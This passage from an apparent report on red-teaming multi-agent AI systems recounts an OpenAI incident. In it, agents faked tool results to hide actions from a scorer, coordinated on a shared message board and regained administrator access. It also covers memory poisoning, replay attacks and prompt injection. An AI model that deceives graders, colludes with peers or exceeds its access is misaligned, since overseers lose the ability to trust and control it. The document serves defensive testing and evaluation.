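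The transcripts weren't fully reliable either. At least 96 of them, about 7%, contained tool results that agents had faked while testing ways to hide their actions from the scorer. All the examples the investigators found were small tests. But OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. The two reports may be describing different logs. Even so, a red team that judges agents by their transcripts needs to know whether agents can alter them, and should keep a separate record that the agents can't reach.

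The selection of transcripts also affected the findings. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which contained only around 30% of the relevant activity. The investigators found the faked tool results only after they received a much fuller set.

They also don't know why so many agents stopped on 12 July, though they suspect an outside process ended the runs. The record therefore can't show whether the agents would have fooled the scorer or given up on their own.

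### How it differs from a red-team exercise

In most of the experiments described so far, a tester chose the channel and wrote the hostile message. In this incident, the harmful suggestions came from the agents being tested, and the channel existed only because supposedly separate agents used the same service. The group was also far larger than MAStrike's simulated software company, which had 20 agents, and Microsoft's live platform, which had just over 100.

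Many of the usual defences are designed to keep intruders out. Checking that messages came from genuine agents would not have helped, because all of the messages did. Limiting what each agent could access would have been more useful.

A planned experiment would also have included a comparison group with the same models and tasks but no message board. OpenAI's explanation, a combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from peers, is plausible, but without such a comparison we can't tell how much each factor contributed.

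### Tests for failures without an attacker

A red team can include tasks that can't be completed within the rules. In the purchasing example, the clerk could tell the coordinator to pay every invoice today, including one for €6,000, while the finance manager is away. The system should leave that invoice unpaid and report why. It fails if it splits the payment in two or gets approval from someone else. The tester should repeat the task with the manager available to check that the system can pay the invoice when allowed.

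These tests need to run for as long as the agents would in real use, because OpenAI's agents were more likely to join the board the longer they worked. The agents also need a clear way to report that a task is impossible. Otherwise, testers can't tell whether an agent won't ask for help or has no way to ask.

To check for unintended channels, the tester can list every place that more than one agent can reach, including package stores, logs and ticket queues, and then check whether another agent can read what one agent writes there. The agents needed no security flaw to create their first board in May, because OpenAI had given them shared credentials for the service. A tester who looked only for break-ins would have missed it.

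If a channel exists, the tester can run the same tasks with it open and closed, which would provide the comparison missing from the incident. Testers should also clear shared storage between runs. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left and used it to regain administrator access.

Tests need many agents because the first step may be rare. Once one agent starts a message board, the others only have to find it. But if each agent independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting one, a test with ten agents has only a 1% chance of producing a board, compared with 63% for a test with 1,000.

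Such tests are expensive to run and to study. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 worth of computing credits just to analyse this incident. A cheaper option is to give a small group of agents a board that already contains messages from other agents, then see which of them join in. This would measure how agents respond to a board, but not how often they create one.

The team should also rehearse stopping a run. Two weeks before the attack, OpenAI's staff had traced unusual activity to agents using a message board, but according to OpenAI, its significance wasn't clear to the leaders responsible for incident response.

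### What OpenAI has adopted

OpenAI has reported adopting part of this. After the incident, it created an evaluation that measures how often a model working on ExploitGym compromises systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases when the model ran with the instructions and software OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI doesn't say whether the agents in these experiments could read messages from other agents, so the improvement may not hold for a group.

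OpenAI also says it is expanding its training and evaluations for interactions between agents, including messages over unverified channels. It plans to make unauthorised coordination between agents a reason to alert staff. Its report gives no results from tests with deliberately impossible tasks, shared channels or large groups. Wijk and colleagues did not examine these planned changes, so the only evidence of adoption is OpenAI's own account, which doesn't cover other developers.

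## How findings are reported and used

People deciding whether to trust a multi-agent system usually haven't tested it themselves, so they depend on what others chose to report, and different kinds of document leave out different things. For example, outsiders know what OpenAI changed after the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI described it.

A research paper usually explains the attack and gives success rates, but often for a system the researchers built themselves, running on models that customers may have stopped using. A benchmark score makes systems easier to compare but combines the results of many attacks into one number. CAISI's 57%, for example, is an average across goals as different as sending a harmless email and holding the user's files to ransom.

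A vulnerability notice lists the affected product, the severity of the flaw and often the version that fixes it. Microsoft counts 99 notices published in 2025 for software that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools. Such counts partly depend on how hard people have looked for flaws. Notices also cover only flaws in a specific product, so there may be nothing to report in one when a coordinating agent accepts a false summary while every program works as designed.

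Incident reports describe actual harm, but they have no comparison group, and the company involved often controls the records, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack.

A system card is a document in which an AI developer describes a model's abilities, its risks and the developer's safety tests. It covers the model, but delegation failures also depend on the agents around it. Microsoft warns that evaluating a model alone won't reveal one agent deceiving another about its permissions. A high refusal rate in a card is therefore weak evidence that a group of agents will behave safely. To be useful for multi-agent systems, a card would have to state whether the tested agents exchanged messages, what each could do, and whether any result delayed or restricted the release.

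A taxonomy sorts possible failures into named types. It can give a tester ideas, but it doesn't show how often each type occurs.

### A minimum report

A reader needs nine pieces of information to judge a result and repeat the test. The table gives them for the purchasing system, using the earlier invented figures and some new ones.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| System diagram | Inbox to mail reader to coordinator to payer to bank; the clerk gives tasks to the coordinator |
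| Permissions | The mail reader can read the inbox; the payer can send up to €5,000 without approval |
| Attacker's position | A stranger who knows the company's email address |
| Model versions | The exact version behind each agent, with the test dates |
| Number of tries | Ten emails per invoice run, with all memory cleared after each |
| Denominator | 30 payments in 200 attempts, spread over 12 of 20 runs |
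| Judge | A program that reads the bank's records |
| Normal task performance | 97 of 100 honest invoices paid before the fix, 91 after |
| Result after the fix | 4 payments in 200 attempts, using emails rewritten to get past the fix |

As the last two rows show, the fix cut false payments from 15% of attempts to 2%, but the company now fails to pay six more legitimate invoices in every hundred.

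The first two rows matter more in multi-agent tests than in tests of a single model. Without them, a reader can't tell whether the attack crossed a boundary or whether the same route exists in another system.

### Two published reports

CAISI's post on agent hijacking is one of the better public reports. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) is weaker. The Alliance is an industry association that writes security guidance, and PyRIT is Microsoft's open-source tool for automating red-team attacks.

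| Item | CAISI | Cloud Security Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| System diagram | Four named public test environments, one agent | The testing tool's workflow, but no agent system |
| Permissions | Stated for one test, which gave the agent a command line in a container | Roles exist only in the prompts |
| Attacker's position | Can plant text in data the agent reads | Not fixed |
| Model versions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 release | GPT-4, with no release date |
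| Number of tries | 1 and 25 | Up to five turns in a sample script, number of runs missing |
| Denominator | Five malicious goals, number of user tasks missing | Missing |
| Judge | Success means the agent completed the malicious task | Language-model scorers, with no accuracy figure |
| Normal task performance | Missing | Missing |
| Result after a fix | Missing | Missing |

Even the stronger report leaves out two of the nine items entirely. Readers can find some of the other missing details in the version of the test software that CAISI published.

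The comparison is a little unfair to the Alliance, which was evaluating a tool and had no system to repair. But it summarises its findings in percentages that readers could easily mistake for measurements. It gives PyRIT 80% for testing agents through prompts and 40% for checking what agents do, without explaining how it arrived at either figure. The report's table has seven rows on testing agents. PyRIT fully supports three of them, partly supports two and doesn't support the other two, one of which is coordination between agents.

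The table also rates PyRIT's tests of role escalation as ready for production. In these tests, a prompt tells the model that it has a more powerful role, and a scorer checks whether the model refuses to act on that claim. PyRIT doesn't control any real permissions and can't see tool calls. A model that accepts the claim may therefore have no way to use its new role, and one that refuses in its reply might still have called a tool. The Alliance acknowledges these limits, but a reader who saw only the rating would conclude that PyRIT tests actual privilege escalation.

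### Microsoft's taxonomy and its revision

Microsoft published its taxonomy of agent failures in April 2025 and revised it in June 2026, and its accounts of the evidence behind the first version differ. The 2025 announcement, *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents*, lists internal red teaming of Microsoft's own agents first, then review within the company and interviews with outside developers. The paper itself, *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues), starts with the interviews, then describes discussions across the company, and says that the team also tested existing systems and reviewed code. In June 2026, Microsoft called the first version "largely forward-looking" and said it was based on interviews, threat modelling (working out from a system's design how someone might attack it) and early experience.

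The paper illustrates many of the failures on the list with invented scenarios. This matters to anyone using the list, because a reader of the announcement could reasonably have assumed that red teamers had seen most of the failures happen.

For the second version, Microsoft drew on twelve months of tests on deployed systems and added seven types of failure:

- compromised plugins and other components from suppliers
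- hijacked goals
- escalation through trust between agents
- visual attacks on agents that operate a screen
- early content in a session that biases later steps
- abuse of MCP and plugins
- disclosure of how the system works

Microsoft says the tests confirmed some of the first version's predictions and falsified others, but its announcement doesn't identify which. A list of the failed predictions would help testers decide where not to spend their time.

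The entry on trust between agents covers a compromised agent that gives an orchestrator false information about its identity or permissions. The orchestrator then gives it more power because nothing independently checks the claim. The 2025 list had an entry for impersonation, in which an attacker adds an agent with the same name as a real one, such as "security_agent", and receives work meant for the real agent. The new entry also covers an agent that belongs to the system and gives its true name but exaggerates its permissions.

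Microsoft says that operational data justified including all seven additions. Yet its summary of the red team's findings covers approval bypass, prompt injection, poisoned memory, contaminated sessions and disclosure, but not trust between agents. Other researchers have shown that an attack exploiting this trust is possible, but the announcement gives no evidence of how often Microsoft's testers achieved it.

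### What the identity checks would catch

As a remedy, Microsoft proposes verifying an agent's identity cryptographically instead of inferring it from the agent's place in the workflow. The company that runs the system gives each agent a credential at creation, and every message carries proof of who sent it. When an agent hands over work, the orchestrator rejects any role the agent claims for itself.

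In the purchasing system, the mail reader would sign its messages with a secret key. Software around the coordinator would check the signature, then look up the mail reader's permissions in a list the company maintains. Four tests show the limits of this protection.

| Message the tester sends | Would the identity check stop it? |
|---|---|
| A payment order in the coordinator's name, without the coordinator's signature | Yes |
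| A correctly signed message in which the mail reader claims it may order payments | Yes, if permissions come only from the company's list |
| Monday's genuine payment order, copied and sent again on Tuesday | Only if the software also detects repeats |
| A correctly signed summary that repeats the stranger's claim about approval | No |

The third message is a replay attack. Its signature is still valid because the coordinator did sign the order once. Velida, in *Preventing Insecure Inter-Agent Communication in AI Agents*, shows how a developer could prevent this in a hypothetical health application. Each message includes a unique number and the time it was sent. The receiving software rejects any message that is more than five minutes old or has a number it has already seen. Five minutes would probably be too short for a payment that waits for the finance manager, so the purchasing company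 would need a longer limit and would have to store the numbers for longer too.

The fourth message is the original theft of the €4,800. No agent lies about its identity or permissions, and the mail reader isn't compromised, so the theft also falls outside Microsoft's new entry. A red team that tested delegation using only that entry would miss it.

Testers should also confirm that the software enforces the result of the signature check instead of leaving enforcement to the agents, as happened in the Hugging Face incident.

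### What the main guidance asks of testers

Three other organizations offer guidance that overlaps with Microsoft's. OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software flaws, published a top ten list of security risks for agents in December 2025. The Cloud Security Alliance wrote its *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* with an OWASP project. NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, publishes general frameworks for AI risk.

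| Guidance | What it says about delegation | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's taxonomy | Test whether an orchestrator accepts false claims of identity or permission | No; Microsoft calls it "a threat modeling tool, not a compliance checklist" |
| OWASP's top ten | Treat inherited access and unprotected messages between agents as major risks | No |
| Cloud Security Alliance's guide | Test whether agents inherit or keep privileges they shouldn't have | No |
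| CAISI's hijacking post | Nothing specific, since it tests a single agent | No |

A customer could make any of these documents binding by writing it into a contract, but the contract would have to specify the tests, because a clause such as "follow the OWASP list" lets the supplier decide what counts as following it.

The Alliance gives testers the most direct instructions. In one test based on its guide, the tester temporarily raises an agent's role, has the agent try a restricted action, then lowers the role and checks whether the extra access has gone. In another, the tester moves the agent through several roles and checks whether permissions accumulate. In the purchasing system, the company might raise the payer's limit to €10,000 while the finance manager is on holiday. After restoring the old limit, the tester would request €6,000. The payer should ask for approval for that payment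 and for any task it accepted during the holiday but hasn't yet carried out.

OWASP's list covers delegation mainly in two entries. The first, on identity and privilege, is about agents reusing, escalating or leaking access they have inherited, according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*. The second is about insecure communication between agents. For this entry, OWASP's advice as quoted by Velida is mostly a list of controls to build, including encryption, signatures and replay protection. A tester can test each control by trying to do what it should prevent, but has to choose the attacker's position and how to measure success.

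*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) says the risks are not theoretical, and it names an incident or a demonstrated attack for six of the ten. The other four, which are the closest to delegation and approval, are identity and privilege abuse, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, and people's misplaced trust in agents. When OWASP published the list, the entries on groups of agents had less public evidence than the rest, but by October 2026 there were public examples of all four risks, including the Microsoft and ServiceNow cases.

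CAISI's advice to adapt attacks, repeat them and report results for each malicious goal separately also applies to delegation, though CAISI hasn't shown how the results change when one agent passes a task to another. NIST was still asking for views in 2026. Nguyen and colleagues wrote their review of security frameworks in response to one of its requests for information, which impose no obligations.

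The organisations also rely on one another. Pete Bryan, who led Microsoft's first taxonomy, and his colleague Dan Jones reviewed OWASP's list, as did NIST's Apostol Vassilev. According to Sotiropoulos and colleagues, Microsoft's taxonomy refers to an earlier OWASP document. Review by competent outsiders is useful, but a reader should not count a risk that appears on all these lists as several independent findings, just as Microsoft's agents should not have counted three auditors registered by one attacker as independent.

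### Gaps in the frameworks

Nguyen and colleagues compared 16 security frameworks in March 2026. They had a generative model propose about 1,700 threats to multi-agent systems, had a specialist review them, and organised the result into 193 main items in nine categories. They scored every framework on each item using a three-point scale.

The frameworks scored lowest on non-determinism (the same agents can act differently from one run to the next), with an average of 1.231. Data leakage was next lowest, at 1.340. Nguyen and colleagues expected an average of at least 2. Five items received no coverage from any framework.

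OWASP's agent guidance came first overall with 65.3%, yet Nguyen and colleagues also conclude that no framework covers a majority of any category. Both can be true if the scale runs from 1 to 3 and the percentage is the average score divided by 3. OWASP's average would then be 1.96, just short of the expected 2, and a framework that ignored every threat would still score 33%. So 65.3% should not be taken to mean that OWASP covers two-thirds of the threats.

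The weak score for non-determinism is plausible. If a framework requires companies to report whether they tested an attack, but not how many times, a single failed attempt will count as evidence of safety. The exact scores are less reliable because they depend on a list that a model drafted. They also measure only what the frameworks discuss, so a document could score well by mentioning every threat, even if the controls it recommends don't work.

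Such lists are still useful for finding test cases that a team hasn't thought of. One item describes a system that approves requests automatically if nobody answers in time. An attacker could submit a request on a Friday evening, and a two-hour limit would expire before anyone returned on Monday. Nguyen and colleagues give no evidence of how common this setting is, but a tester can check for it in a few minutes.

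### One finding, followed for a year

The attack on an email assistant in Microsoft's 2025 paper shows how a finding moves from a test into guidance. The assistant, which Microsoft built on GPT-4o, could answer an email, ignore it or notify its user, and it decided what to remember. The attacker sent one ordinary-looking email with a request to forward future messages about the company's code. The assistant stored the request as a fact about how it should work.

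The team then sent 30 emails, ten for each of the three possible actions. The ten that needed an answer were all about the company's code. The assistant forwarded four of these to the attacker and replied to the other six without checking its memory. After the developers told it to check its memory before answering any email, the forwarding rate rose above 80%. The initial 40% rate is only a rough estimate because, with just ten emails, the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. It is still clear from the record that the new instruction caused the increase. This is worrying because telling an assistant to consult its memory is a normal way to make it more useful.

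Bryan and colleagues' work is good by the standard of the minimum report. They describe the system, the model, the attacker's position and the number of attempts, and add that the assistant still handled unrelated emails correctly. They recommend requiring outside authentication or validation before the assistant stores anything, and checking stored items before it uses them. They didn't rerun the attack with either defence in place.

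The finding changed published guidance. The 2025 announcement singled out poisoned memory as particularly insidious and repeated the advice, and OWASP included poisoned memory in its top ten later that year. But in June 2026, Microsoft reported that its red team still poisoned memory "at high frequency" in deployed systems, often by planting the instruction in outside content. Microsoft's new advice includes tracking where each piece of context came from and limiting how much outside content a session can take in.

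This history shows that an attack can continue to work on real products even after the finding appears in two well-known lists. It doesn't show that the 2025 advice was bad, because Microsoft doesn't say which of the tested systems had followed it, and the success rate might have been higher without it.

### Changed documents and changed products

Much of OWASP's evidence for its influence concerns documents. Sotiropoulos and colleagues say that NVIDIA's safety framework draws heavily on OWASP's guide to threat modelling, and that products from Amazon and Microsoft refer to OWASP's list of threats or build it in. Their one clear case of deployment is GoDaddy, an internet domain company, which put OWASP's proposed naming service for agents into production. That product change came from a design proposal, and they don't report that it stopped any attack.

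CAISI staff repaired faults in AgentDojo's test scenarios, added new malicious tasks such as stealing all of a user's cloud files, and released the updated version. This gives other researchers a better test, but it did not directly make any agent safer.

A report can show that a finding changed a product only if it identifies the version or setting that changed and connects the change to the finding. Google's removal of two automated processes from its agent toolkit's project meets this standard. Somebody also has to repeat the attack, including a version written to get past the fix, to show that the change worked. The Bedrock tests did this only in part, because the researchers repeated their attacks with Amazon's filter on but don't report adapting them to it.

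A company reading such reports can apply the same distinction to itself. Suppose its red team finds that the coordinator accepts false claims of approval. A new paragraph in the security policy shows that somebody read the finding, while a new version of the coordinator shows that somebody acted on it. The first evidence that the company is less likely to lose money comes when the red team repeats the test and gets 4 payments in 200 attempts, compared with 30 before.

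### How much of an attack to publish

Researchers who publish an attack in full let others check the claim and test their own systems. The conversation logs from *Agents of Chaos* led to corrections of the paper. Published details also help customers find out whether a vendor has dealt with a problem, as happened with Amazon's AgentCore toolkit.

The case for withholding details depends on how well attacks transfer. CAISI's new attacks also worked in simulated workplaces they weren't written for, so a published attack might work against systems its writers never saw. The new attacks succeeded far more often than the older ones, so their text would be very useful to an attacker. It would be about as useful to a defender, who would otherwise test against the weaker attacks and feel safe.

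Keeping an attack's text secret protects less when the attack is simple. Bryan and colleagues printed their malicious email in full and described the setup in enough detail to rebuild the test. The harmful part of the email is a single polite request, which almost anyone could write after hearing the idea. Secrecy protects more when an automated search has refined the text over thousands of runs, because an attacker without the same computing budget might not find it.

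Researchers who find an ordinary software flaw commonly wait to publish it until the vendor has released a fix. This is harder to do when agents misread persuasive text, because blocking one wording may leave many others that work, and the problem may never be fully fixed. A reasonable compromise is to publish the nine items in the minimum report immediately, give the exact text of the attack to the vendor and to testers who need to check a repair, and set a date for releasing the rest.

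The delay before publishing a finding should be shorter when the vendor says the behaviour is intended, as ServiceNow did. The vendor won't fix it in that case, so customers need to know which settings to change and enough about the attack to check that the change worked.
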